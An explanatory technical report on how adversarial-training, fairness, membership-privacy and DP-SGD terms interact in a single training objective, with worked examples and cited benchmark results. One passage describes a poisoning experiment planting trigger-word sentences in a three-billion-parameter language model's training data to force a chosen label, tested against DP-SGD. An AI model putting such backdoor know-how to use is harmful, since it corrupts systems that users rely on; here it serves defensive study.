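# Conflicting regularisation terms in a single training objective: defence strength, model accuracy and the limits of tuning

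## Training losses, penalty terms and how a defence is measured

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that turns an input such as a photograph or a loan application into an output such as a label or a probability. Training searches for parameter values that make the outputs agree with known answers. Developers often want the model to meet other goals too, such as withstanding manipulated inputs, keeping its training records private or treating demographic groups alike. A common way to pursue these goals is to add a term for each one to the quantity that training minimises.

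### The training objective

Write $f_\theta$ for a model with parameters $\theta$, and suppose the training set holds $n$ examples, each an input $x_i$ with its correct label $y_i$. A loss function $\ell$ scores every prediction, and a worse prediction gets a higher score. Classifiers mostly use cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label: a probability of 0.9 costs about 0.11, a probability of 0.1 about 2.3. The average over the training set is the task loss:

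$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i)$$

The gradient $\nabla L(\theta)$ is a list with one number per parameter. Each number gives the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter rises while the others stay fixed. The list as a whole points in the direction of steepest increase, so a gradient step moves the parameters a short distance $\eta$ the opposite way:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta)$$

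Training repeats this step many thousands of times, usually with a gradient estimated from a small random batch of examples.

A penalty term $R(\theta)$ is a further quantity that takes high values when the model has some unwanted property. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of how defences affect risks they were not built for, write the objective with one such term, $L(\theta) + \lambda R(\theta)$. Its traditional purpose is to curb overfitting, which is good performance on the training examples and worse performance on new ones. With $K$ penalty terms the objective becomes

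$$J(\theta) = L(\theta) + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \lambda_k R_k(\theta)$$

This is a weighted sum with coefficients $\lambda_k$ that the developer fixes before training. Its gradient is the same weighted sum of the separate gradients, so every step has a single direction for all the aims.

A one-parameter example shows the effect of the penalty coefficient $\lambda$. Let the task loss be $(\theta-3)^2$ and the penalty $\theta^2$. With $\lambda = 0$, the best value is $\theta = 3$, which gives a task loss of 0 and a penalty of 9. With $\lambda = 1$, the best value is $\theta = 1.5$, and both the task loss and the penalty are 2.25. With $\lambda = 2$, the best value is $\theta = 1$, so the penalty falls to 1 and the task loss rises to 4.

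Two important defences fit this formula only loosely. Adversarial training computes the task loss on inputs altered to cause errors. DP-SGD changes the gradient step by clipping each example's gradient and adding noise. Both still affect the same parameters as the rest of the objective.

### Why one model may need three kinds of protection

In an evasion attack, an attacker alters an input, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the model gets it wrong. In membership inference, an attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training data. A group disparity is a systematic difference in a model's decisions or errors between groups, such as women and men.

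These are practical concerns. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, cites a face-recognition service that found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its identity checks in the second half of 2020. It also notes that membership in the training data can itself be sensitive, as when the data come from a study of patients with a rare disease.

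A bank's loan model could face all three problems at once. Some applicants have a reason to distort their answers, the training data are customers' financial histories, and the bank is accountable for how it treats different groups. Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) observe in *AMULET* that most defences address a single risk. Regulators in several jurisdictions, however, are drafting frameworks that require developers to assess a model against several risks.

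### The yardsticks

Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked test inputs that the model labels correctly. Robust accuracy, also called accuracy under attack, is the share that the model still labels correctly after an attack has changed each input within a set limit. The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It takes gradient steps on the input instead of the parameters, in the direction that raises the loss, and after each step moves the input back within the limit if it has gone outside. Reporting both accuracies has become standard, according to *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026).

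Clean accuracy and accuracy under attack can differ widely. Waheed and colleagues trained an undefended classifier on photographs of celebrities and measured 91% clean accuracy and 10% accuracy under the PGD attack. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 60,000 small photographs, adversarial training with a tight limit on the alterations raised accuracy under attack from 24% to 67% and lowered clean accuracy from 83% to 81%.

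The privacy budget $\varepsilon$ comes from differential privacy, a property of a randomised training procedure $\mathcal{M}$. Take any two training sets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and any set $O$ of possible results. The procedure is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if

$$\Pr[\mathcal{M}(D) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal{M}(D') \in O] + \delta$$

where $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure. A low budget means that the finished model would look much the same with or without any one person's record, so an attacker can learn little about whether the record was there. The factor $e^\varepsilon$ grows quickly. It is about 2.7 at $\varepsilon = 1$ and nearly 3,000 at $\varepsilon = 8$; at 19.61, the value that Vassilev and colleagues give for the 2020 US census release, it exceeds 300 million. Since the budget is a proved worst-case bound, a high value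 does not show that a model leaks. It shows that the proof offers little reassurance.

Membership-inference success depends on the attack used to measure it. The simplest score is balanced accuracy, the attack's accuracy on an equal mix of members and non-members, where guessing gets 50%. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, objected that this average hides whether the attack can identify anyone with confidence. They proposed the true-positive rate (the share of members that the attack identifies) at a false-positive rate (the share of non-members that it wrongly names) of 0.1% or less. Their own attack, LiRA, trains many "shadow" models, some with a given record and some without, and tests which group the target model's confidence on that record resembles more. In CIFAR-10 results that Waheed and colleagues quote, LiRA's balanced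 accuracy was only 63.8%, but at a false-positive rate of 0.1% it found 8.4% of the members, 84 times as many as guessing would.

For fairness, let $\hat{Y}=1$ be the favourable decision, $Y$ the true outcome and $A$ the group, with values $a$ and $b$. The demographic parity gap compares how often each group gets the favourable decision:

$$\left|\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a) - \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=b)\right|$$

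The equalised odds gap makes the comparison separately among people with the same true outcome and takes the larger difference:

$$\max_{y \in \{0,1\}} \left|\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a, Y=y) - \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=b, Y=y)\right|$$

Some software averages the two differences instead, so published figures are not always comparable. The choice between the equalised odds gap and the demographic parity gap matters more. If 80% of applicants in one group and 60% in another would repay a loan, a lender who predicted repayment perfectly would have an equalised odds gap of zero but a demographic parity gap of 20 percentage points.

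### The penalty is only a stand-in

Training rarely optimises any of these measures directly. Accuracy counts right and wrong answers, so it stays flat under most tiny changes to the parameters and then jumps, which gives gradient descent no useful gradient. An attack that needs hundreds of shadow models takes far too much computation to rerun at every step. Developers therefore minimise a smoother loss that takes less computation and measure the protection afterwards, but the loss can improve much more than the protection does.

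*Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models* (Song and Mittal, 2020) re-examined a defence of this kind. The defence's developers trained a neural network to carry out membership inference and added that network's success, multiplied by a coefficient, to the task loss. They reported that attack accuracy fell to 51.6% on a dataset of shopping records and 51.0% on one of hospital records, barely above guessing. Song and Mittal attacked the same defence with simple threshold rules on the model's outputs and reached 59.5% and 58.6%. The penalty had mostly protected against one kind of attack. Stopping training early, a standard remedy for overfitting, protected the records about as well as the penalty did.

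In robustness research, too, some defences hide the gradients that an attack like PGD needs but leave the underlying weakness in place, a failure known as gradient masking. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* recounts how the scores of many well-regarded models dropped significantly when Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack, a more demanding set of attacks.

Even a strong attack can understate leakage if the tester averages its results over everyone. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, imagine a defence that reveals whether one particular person was in the training data and protects everybody else perfectly. On a dataset of 50,000 records, the attack's true-positive rate would exceed its false-positive rate by at most 1 in 50,000, so the defence would pass the usual test. To address this, they planted records that mimic the most exposed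 ones and adapted the attack to each defence. Under this test, five published defences leaked about ten times as much as earlier evaluations had suggested. DP-SGD protected privacy better than all five at similar accuracy, even with so little noise that its formal guarantee was meaningless.

Measurements can also overstate the risk. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel and Sánchez, 2026) finds that ordinary precautions against overfitting weaken LiRA considerably. It also questions the practice of testing attacks on equal numbers of members and non-members. At the CIFAR-10 rates above, about 99% of the attacker's accusations are correct when the numbers are equal, but 46% are correct when one candidate in a hundred is a member. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer,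 2026) concludes that developers who rely on such attacks may give up accuracy for protection they do not need.

The disagreement is largely about whether to measure the risk to the most exposed person from a well-equipped attacker or the risk to the typical person from a plausible one. Either can be a sensible choice. A comparison of defences must adapt the attack to each model it tests, because the attack can determine whether a trade-off appears at all. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) examines defences against the reconstruction of training data, several of which earlier work had listed as exceptions to the pattern that this kind of privacy reduces robustness to evasion. Under adapted attacks, measures of robustness predicted leakage much better, even for defences not used to fit the prediction, and the supposed exceptions largely followed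 the pattern.

### Side effects and clashes between defences

A defence against one risk can change a model's exposure to another. Adversarial training, for instance, guards against evasion but may make membership inference easier. Aalto University's *Deployment Concerns for ML Systems* (2026) distinguishes this side effect of a single defence from a clash, in which two defences weaken each other when combined. For example, some owners use fingerprinting to identify stolen copies of their model by how the copies respond to adversarial inputs, but adversarial training removes the weakness that the fingerprint depends on.

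Duddu and colleagues conjecture that the side effects of defences share two underlying causes, overfitting and memorisation. Memorisation of a record here means how much more likely the model is to label that record correctly when it was in the training set than when it was not. Many attacks exploit overfitting or memorisation, so a defence that changes either also changes how well those attacks work. For example, adversarial training makes a model fit both its training records and altered copies of them. Its outputs on those records then differ more from its outputs on other data, and membership inference relies on that difference.

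Duddu and colleagues derive a rule of thumb from this in their survey. It starts with a list of factors that influence overfitting and memorisation, such as dataset size, model capacity and the distance of records from the decision boundary. If a defence pushes a factor in the direction that favours an attack, the risk is likely to rise; where factors have opposing effects, an expert has to judge which one dominates. The rule agreed with most of the interactions already in the literature, and Duddu and colleagues then tested it on two new ones. For one, they predicted that a fairness defence would make it harder to reconstruct a person's attributes from the model's output, at least when there were few attributes. On census data with ten attributes, the attacker's reconstruction error rose from 0.85 to 0.95, while clean accuracy fell from 84% to 78%. With 20 or 30 attributes the advantage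 disappeared, as they had expected.

That is encouraging but limited evidence. Duddu and colleagues chose the two cases because they were easy to implement, and they state that the framework shows correlation, not causation, and may leave out other causes.

Amulet, the software library that Waheed and colleagues built, makes such tests easier to run by putting attacks, defences and metrics for eight risks behind one interface. In one of the team's experiments, a defence's side effect depended heavily on the amount of poisoned data. The team planted sentences containing a trigger word in the training data of a language model with three billion parameters, so that the trigger would force a chosen label. With 67 planted sentences out of 67,349, DP-SGD at $\varepsilon = 1$ cut the attack's success rate from 98.9% to 2.0%. With 3,367 planted sentences, the attack still succeeded 98.6% of the time,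 and DP-SGD lowered clean accuracy by 7.6 points. DP-SGD limits the influence of any single record, which gives little protection when thousands of records train the model towards the same label.

Amulet cannot yet combine two defences that both act during training, such as adversarial training and DP-SGD, so it tests side effects but not most conflicts between defences. Def\Con, a separate method from the same research circle, predicts which defences will combine well. Three claims about conflicts within a single weighted sum need testing. The first is that the added terms compete, so a stronger defence reduces accuracy or weakens another defence. The second is that well-chosen coefficients recover only part of the lost accuracy or defence strength. The third is that coefficients tuned on one model family, such as logistic regressions, do not carry over to convolutional networks or transformers.

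## How robustness, fairness and privacy defences change a training step

Defences against evasion, group disparities and membership inference change the training step in different ways. TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, searches for damaging versions of the inputs before it computes the loss. A fairness penalty compares the model's outputs for different groups within the batch. For privacy, a developer can add a penalty that depends on an attacking network, or use DP-SGD, which changes the gradient instead of the loss.

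### The TRADES loss

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split a model's errors under attack into two kinds. The model gets some inputs wrong even without an attack. It gets others right, but they lie so close to the decision boundary, where the predicted label changes, that a permitted alteration pushes them across. TRADES has one term for each kind of error. In the form that most later work uses, the loss for an example $x$ with label $y$ is

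$$\ell(f_\theta(x), y) + \lambda \max_{x'} \mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x')\big)$$

where $x'$ ranges over all versions of $x$ in which no pixel has changed by more than a limit $r$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. For probabilities $p_c$ and $q_c$ over the possible labels $c$, it is $\sum_c p_c \ln(p_c/q_c)$, which is zero when the two sets agree. Zhang and colleagues used the closely related cross-entropy for the penalty, and they wrote the coefficient as $1/\lambda$.

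Suppose there are two labels, and the model gives the correct one a probability of 0.9 on the original image and 0.6 on the worst altered version. The task loss is 0.105 and the KL divergence is 0.226. Raising the penalty's coefficient from 1 to 6 increases the example's total loss from 0.33 to 1.46, and nearly all of the latter comes from the penalty. The model still classifies both images correctly, so the penalty acts before any attack succeeds. The penalty does not use the label, so Zhang and colleagues suggest that unlabelled data could help to compute it. A model that gave every image the same probabilities would have a penalty of zero, and only the task loss discourages that solution.

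Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a neural network, so each training step approximates it:

1. Copy each image in the batch and add a tiny amount of random noise. Without the noise the search could not start, because the divergence is at its minimum when the two images are identical and its gradient there is zero.
2. Run $K$ steps of PGD on the copy, each of which changes every pixel by a small amount $\alpha$ in whichever direction raises the divergence.
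3. Hold the altered images fixed, compute both terms of the loss and take one gradient step on the parameters.

For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues set $r = 0.031$ on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, with $\alpha = 0.007$ and $K = 10$. They say adversarial training typically takes more than ten times as long as ordinary training because the search is repeated. A single large search step would save most of that time, but *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) describes how accuracy under a multi-step attack can then collapse to almost 0% within a few epochs (passes through the training data), while accuracy under the one-step attack rises, sometimes above clean accuracy. One such network, trained against changes of 8/255, lost accuracy sharply under a smaller one-step attack of 2/255 because it had learned to resist only the particular alterations used in training.

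The coefficient controls the trade-off between clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. Zhang and colleagues varied it on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a much easier set of handwritten digits, and tested each model with a multi-step attack.

| Coefficient | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, under attack | MNIST, clean | MNIST, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% | 99.4% | 91.1% |
| 0.2 | 89.6% | 37.7% | 99.4% | 92.2% |
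| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% | 99.3% | 94.8% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% | 99.3% | 95.5% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% | 99.2% | 95.7% |

On CIFAR-10, the first increases in the coefficient improved robust accuracy the most. Raising it from 0.1 to 1 added 18 points of robust accuracy and reduced clean accuracy by 4 points, whereas raising it from 1 to 5 added 6 points and reduced clean accuracy by 5. On MNIST, the loss of clean accuracy was negligible throughout. With a larger network and a coefficient of 6, TRADES reached 84.9% clean accuracy and 56.6% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. The same network without a defence had a clean accuracy of 95.3%.

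Both figures have since risen considerably, mostly for reasons other than the coefficient. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, kept the TRADES loss with a coefficient of 5, trained on 300 million synthetic images and reached 74% accuracy under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026) compared the models on RobustBench, the standard leaderboard for adversarial robustness, with undefended models. The most robust CIFAR-10 model had 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.3% accuracy under AutoAttack. The leaderboard had no model newer than 2024, so these figures may understate what is now possible.

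Bunzel mainly examines how much clean accuracy models lose when they gain that robustness. Across the CIFAR-10 models that defend against the usual attack, clean accuracy was on average 7.6 points below that of an undefended network of the same or a similar design. On ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, the average gap was 8.5 points, against a weaker attack. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, it was 17.5 points, or 14.0 where Bunzel could match the design exactly. The comparison is rough, since the undefended accuracies come from separate papers with different training recipes, and about a quarter of the robust CIFAR-10 models used extra data. Still, only two of the 184 models that Bunzel could match were more accurate than their undefended counterparts, each by less than half a point.

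*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), a study of 1,440 ways to adapt pretrained image models, finds that TRADES did better overall, and significantly better in large models, than plain adversarial training, which has no penalty term.

### Whether robustness has to cost accuracy

The table above shows a trade-off for one training method. Whether any method could avoid a trade-off depends on the data.

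Zhang and colleagues give a simple case in which making a classifier robust to attack must reduce its accuracy on clean inputs. Inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct label alternates in narrow stripes, each as wide as the largest change the attacker can make. A classifier that follows the stripes is always right on clean inputs and always wrong under attack. One that gives every input the same label is right half the time in both cases, because an attacker cannot change its output.

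In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a case that looks more like real data. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The first feature equals $y$ 95% of the time and $-y$ otherwise. There are also $d$ weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\mu y$ and standard deviation 1. With $d = 10{,}000$ and $\mu = 0.03$, any one weak feature is almost useless, but their average gives the right label more than 99% of the time. An attacker who can shift every feature by $2\mu = 0.06$ can move the mean of the weak features from $\mu y$ to $-\mu y$, so their average usually gives the wrong label. A shift of that size hardly changes the first feature, which is $+1$ or $-1$.

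"Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy" proves that in this setting a classifier with a clean error rate of $q$ can have a robust accuracy of at most $19q$. This is because the attack makes some inputs indistinguishable from clean inputs of the other class. If a member of class $+1$ has a correct first feature, the attack makes its weak features look like those of class $-1$, so it looks exactly like a clean member of class $-1$ whose first feature is wrong. The classifier must give both the same label, so it can be right about only one. The attacked inputs make up 95% of their class and the clean ones 5% of theirs, a ratio of 19 to 1. A clean accuracy of 99% therefore allows at most 19% under attack, and 96% allows at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the first feature gets 95% on both. More data would not help, because the limit comes from the distribution itself.

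Real images do seem to contain weak features of this kind. In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) altered medical images imperceptibly so that a trained network assigned each one a randomly chosen wrong class, and then relabelled each image with that class. The new training set would look mislabelled to a specialist. A second network trained on it nevertheless classified 59% of ordinary tissue images correctly (averaged over the classes), compared with 11% for guessing. It can only have learned from patterns that a small attack reverses.

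When Mouton and colleagues used TRADES with a coefficient of 5 to discourage such patterns, clean accuracy on the tissue images fell from 88.6% to 76.1%, and accuracy under AutoAttack was 57.5%. Accuracy on artificially degraded images, such as blurred or noisy ones, rose from 24.9% to 45.8%. The robust models did better on degraded images in four of the five datasets, so a drop in clean accuracy can overstate the loss of accuracy in practice when the images in use differ from the test set.

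Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that common image datasets do not force the trade-off. They found that even the closest two images with different labels in the CIFAR-10 training set differ by 0.212 in at least one pixel value, while the usual attack can change a pixel value by only 0.031. MNIST, SVHN (a set of house numbers) and a subset of ImageNet were also well separated after the researchers set aside a handful of duplicate or very noisy images.

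If images of different classes are always more than $2r$ apart, an accurate and robust classifier exists. It assigns each image to the class with the nearest possible member. An attack moves an image by at most $r$, so the image stays within $r$ of its own class and more than $r$ from every other. This argument does not apply to the example by Tsipras and colleagues because its classes overlap. Its normally distributed features can take any value in either class, and its first feature sometimes indicates the wrong class.

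Yang and colleagues attribute the accuracy loss to current training methods, particularly their poor generalisation. Their TRADES model with a coefficient of 6 correctly classified 98.9% of the CIFAR-10 training images but only 84.5% of the test images. Under attack, its accuracy was about 91% on the training images and 49% on the test images. Dropout, a standard remedy for overfitting that switches off random parts of the network during training, helped more on SVHN than on CIFAR-10. On SVHN with a coefficient of 3, it raised clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and accuracy under attack from 54.4% to 62.4%. On CIFAR-10 with a coefficient of 6, it raised accuracy under attack to 52.3%, but clean accuracy barely changed and remained 9 points below that of an undefended network.

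The two arguments are compatible. Tsipras and colleagues prove that some distributions impose a trade-off, and Yang and colleagues give good evidence that the standard benchmarks are not among them. But the classifier Yang and colleagues describe needs the distance from an image to every possible member of each class, which nobody can know, and its existence does not show that training on a finite set of images can produce a similar one. The useful fragile patterns that Mouton and colleagues found do not prove that a trade-off is unavoidable, because an accurate classifier might not need them.

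In a small human study, Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that about 10% of the CIFAR-10 images altered by AutoAttack no longer matched their original labels. People would therefore score only about 90% on these images, and the trend that Bartoldson and colleagues fitted to their own models also levels off near 90%. They estimate that current methods would need about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations to reach that level, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time. The gap between today's 75% and 90% is therefore mostly due to the methods, as Yang and colleagues had argued, though the last 10 points, from 90% to 100%, may not be worth pursuing.

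### A fairness penalty on a batch of eight

A fairness penalty replaces yes-or-no decisions with the model's probabilities, so that gradient descent can reduce the gap between groups. For demographic parity, a simple version is the squared difference between the groups' average probabilities of a favourable decision:

$$R_{\text{DP}} = (\bar{s}_a - \bar{s}_b)^2$$

Fairness defences have many variants. One by Zafar and colleagues, described in *Fairness Through Robustness* (Nanda, Dooley and colleagues, 2020), evens out the groups' average distance from the decision boundary.

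Suppose a lender's model scores four applicants from group $a$ and four from group $b$, and approves anyone whose predicted probability of repayment is above 0.5.

| | a1 | a2 | a3 | a4 | b1 | b2 | b3 | b4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Predicted probability | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

All eight decisions are correct, and the task loss is 0.299. The average probability is 0.65 in group $a$ and 0.35 in group $b$, so the penalty is $0.30^2 = 0.09$. With a coefficient of 1, the objective is 0.389. The decisions differ more between the groups than the probabilities do. The model approves three of the four applicants in group $a$ and one of the four in group $b$, a demographic parity gap of 50 percentage points.

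The penalty's gradient is $+0.15$ for each probability in group $a$ and $-0.15$ for each one in group $b$, so a step on the penalty alone that could move the probabilities directly would lower the four in group $a$ and raise the four in group $b$ by equal amounts. The penalty's gradient does not depend on who would repay. Applicant a3 would repay, and the task loss has a gradient of $-1/(8 \times 0.6) = -0.21$ for a3's probability. With a penalty coefficient of 1, the total is $-0.06$ and the probability still rises, but more slowly. With a coefficient of 2, the total is $+0.09$ and the probability falls towards a refusal. The same coefficient pushes b2, who would not repay, towards an approval.

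An equalised odds penalty compares the two groups separately among people who would repay and people who would not. Among those who would repay, the average probabilities are 0.77 in group $a$ and 0.70 in group $b$; among those who would not, they are 0.30 and 0.23. Both differences are about 0.07, and the sum of their squares is 0.009, a tenth of the parity penalty. The equalised odds gap in the decisions themselves is zero. In a batch this small, however, the penalty is erratic, because b1 is the only person in group $b$ who would repay. If b1 had scored 0.4, the first difference would have been 0.37, and in a batch without any such person it would be undefined. Batch size therefore matters, along with the coefficient and the choice of gap.

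A constant classifier, which gives everyone the same probability $c$, has a parity penalty of $(c - c)^2 = 0$. It also makes the same decision for everyone, so its demographic parity and equalised odds gaps are both zero, but it gets only four of the eight applicants right. At $c = 0.5$ its task loss is 0.693, and once the coefficient exceeds about 4.4, its objective is lower than that of the accurate model in the table. A model that approved a1, a2, b1 and b2 would also achieve parity and would get six of the eight right. Because the penalty alone cannot distinguish these two models, a small fairness gap means little unless accuracy is reported with it.

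Six out of eight is also the best accuracy that exact parity allows in this batch. If a model approves a share $s$ of a group in which a share $\pi$ would repay, it must be wrong about at least $|s - \pi|$ of that group. With two groups of equal size and the same $s$ for both, the overall error is at least half the difference between their repayment rates, which is 25% here and would be 10% if the rates were 80% and 60%. Equalised odds sets no minimum error, because a perfect predictor satisfies it. Nanda and colleagues note that infinitely many decision boundaries can give the same accuracy on a test set, so a penalty may sometimes lead to a fairer model that is just as accurate. In practice the penalty often lowers accuracy, as in the census experiment by Duddu and colleagues.

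### Membership inference as a penalty

*Machine Learning with Membership Privacy using Adversarial Regularization* (2018), by Nasr and colleagues, introduced the membership-inference penalty that Song and Mittal re-examined. Their method trains two networks together, the model $f_\theta$ and a second network $I$. $I$ receives the model's output for a record along with the correct label, and estimates the probability that the record is in the training set.

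As Song and Mittal describe it, each training step has two parts. The attacking network first improves its ability to tell training records from held-out ones, by maximising

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{training}} \ln I(f_\theta(x), y) + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{\text{held out}} \ln\big(1 - I(f_\theta(x), y)\big)$$

where $m$ is the number of held-out records. The model then takes a step to reduce its own objective:

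$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{training}} \Big[\ell(f_\theta(x), y) + \lambda \ln I(f_\theta(x), y)\Big]$$

If the attacking network gives a training record a membership score of 0.8, the logarithm is $-0.22$. If training changes the model's output so that the score drops to 0.5, the logarithm becomes $-0.69$, and the record's contribution to the objective falls by $0.47\lambda$. The coefficient $\lambda$ thus sets how much added prediction error can be offset by making the model's outputs on training records look like its outputs on other data.

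The structure resembles TRADES, with an inner search for the strongest attack and an outer step that trains against it. It also shares the weakness that the defence is only as good as the search, and Song and Mittal's simple threshold rules defeated it. Because the penalty is averaged over records, each one contributes only a tiny share, so training does little to focus the attacking network on the few people who are most exposed.

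Later attacks, such as LiRA and those that Aerni and colleagues adapted to each defence, target those people. Researchers had taken low attack accuracy as evidence of privacy, but the leakage that these stronger attacks revealed suggested that the earlier attacks had simply been weak. A penalty of this kind can still make common attacks harder, but its value at the end of training shows only that one particular attack network failed.

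### DP-SGD and its guarantee

DP-SGD, which Abadi and colleagues published in 2016, adds no term to the loss. For a batch of $B$ examples it computes a separate gradient $g_i$ for each, shortens any that are longer than a limit $C$, adds random noise to the sum and takes a step with the result:

$$\bar{g}_i = \frac{g_i}{\max(1, \|g_i\|/C)}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \frac{\eta}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B} \bar{g}_i + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2C^2\mathbf{I})\right)$$

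Here $\|g_i\|$ is the length of the gradient, and the last term is an independent random number for each parameter, with standard deviation $\sigma C$.

This example uses a model with two parameters, a batch of two examples, and $C = \sigma = 1$. The first example's gradient is $(3, 4)$, which has length 5, and the second's is $(0.6, -0.8)$, which has length 1. Ordinary training would use their average, $(1.8, 1.6)$. DP-SGD divides the first gradient by 5 to get $(0.6, 0.8)$ and leaves the second unchanged. The clipped gradients add up to $(1.2, 0)$. If the random noise is $(-0.5, 0.9)$, the noisy sum is $(0.7, 0.9)$, and dividing by two gives $(0.35, 0.45)$. Clipping changes the direction of the step as well as its length, because the first example no longer dominates, and the noise then changes the direction again.

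The privacy guarantee requires both clipping and noise. Clipping prevents any record from shifting the sum by more than $C$, and the noise is large enough to obscure a shift of that size. Removing the first example, for instance, would change the clipped sum from $(1.2, 0)$ to $(0.6, -0.8)$, a change of length 1. Without clipping, that example would have shifted the sum by 5, and a more unusual one might have shifted it by 500, so no fixed amount of noise would have been enough. An accounting method then adds up the small leakage from all the steps to give the privacy budget $\varepsilon$. Drawing the batches at random reduces the total, since steps that leave a record out leak nothing about it.

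This reasoning makes no assumption about the attacker. Whatever rule someone uses to infer membership from the finished model, the definition of differential privacy implies that

$$\text{true-positive rate} \le e^{\varepsilon} \times \text{false-positive rate} + \delta$$

At $\varepsilon = 1$ and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, an attack can identify at most about 0.27% of members, plus the small allowance $\delta$. LiRA identified 8.4% of members on an undefended CIFAR-10 model. At $\varepsilon = 8$ the bound exceeds 100% and so rules out nothing, although the noise may still defeat every attack tried so far. The penalty of Nasr and colleagues gives no comparable bound at any coefficient, because it neither limits a single record's influence nor hides it with noise.

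Clipping and noise both reduce accuracy. Clipping weakens the examples with the largest gradients, which are usually those the model still gets wrong. The noise grows with the size of the model. Its typical length is $\sigma C\sqrt{d}$ for $d$ parameters, while the sum of the clipped gradients has length at most $BC$. With ten million parameters, $\sigma = 1$ and batches of 1,000, the noise is at least three times as long as that sum. Much of the noise cancels out over many steps, and larger batches help, but the remainder slows learning. DP-SGD also lowered the language model's accuracy in the poisoning experiment by Waheed and colleagues.

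The noise level $\sigma$, the share of the data in each batch and the number of steps together determine $\varepsilon$ for a given $\delta$. The clipping limit $C$ does not affect $\varepsilon$, since the noise scales with $C$, but a limit that is too low distorts the gradient and one that is too high adds more noise than necessary. None of these settings works like a penalty coefficient. Some other private methods add noise to the loss function or to the finished parameters, but their proofs usually need a convex loss (one shaped like a single bowl), which neural networks do not have. DP-SGD works without convexity, but in its standard form it needs a loss that splits into one part per example. The task loss and the TRADES penalty split this way, but a parity penalty does not, because each example's contribution depends on the others in the batch.

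## What it means for two terms to conflict

"Conflict" between two terms can mean three different things. Gradient conflict occurs at a single point in training when the gradients of the two terms have a negative inner product, so a small gradient step that lowers one raises the other. A trade-off exists when the terms have different minimisers (the parameter values at which each is lowest), so no single setting of the parameters is best for both. A loss of measured protection occurs when a defence in the finished model scores worse on its own metric, such as accuracy under attack, than it did before the developer added another term. Gradient conflict is the easiest to measure, but it implies neither of the others.

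### Opposing gradients with a shared solution

Take a model with two parameters, $x$ and $y$, and an objective with two terms, $(x+y)^2$ and $(x-2y)^2$. At $(1,0)$, both terms equal 1 and their gradients are $(2,2)$ and $(2,-4)$. The inner product of the gradients is $2\times2 + 2\times(-4) = -4$. Dividing it by the product of the gradients' lengths gives the cosine of the angle between them, which ranges from $-1$ (opposite directions) to $1$ (the same direction). Here the cosine is about $-0.32$, so the terms are in gradient conflict. A gradient descent step on the first term alone, with learning rate 0.1, moves the model to $(0.8, -0.2)$, where the first term has fallen to 0.36 and the second has risen to 1.44.

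A descent step of the same size on the sum of the two terms leads to $(0.6, 0.2)$, where both terms are lower, at 0.64 and 0.04. Further steps bring the parameters arbitrarily close to the origin, where both terms are zero. The cosine between the gradients stays at $-0.32$ throughout, so they oppose each other at every step even though the run sacrifices neither term.

### Terms with different minimisers

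Suppose a model has one parameter $w$. The task loss is $(w-2)^2$, defence A adds the penalty $w^2$, and defence B adds the penalty $(w-3)^2$.

| Objective | Best $w$ | Task loss | Penalty A | Penalty B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task loss + A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Task loss + A + B | 5/3 | 0.11 | 2.78 | 1.78 |
| Task loss + 3A + B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Adding B moves the minimum from 1 to 5/3 and nearly triples A's penalty. The task loss falls, because B pulls $w$ towards the task's own minimum at 2. A new defence can therefore weaken an old one while accuracy rises. To bring $w$ back to 1, the developer has to raise A's coefficient from 1 to 3, which returns B's penalty to 4, its value before B was added. With only one parameter, restoring A's effect removes B's entirely. A network with millions of parameters may be able to satisfy both terms better, but only experiments can show how much.

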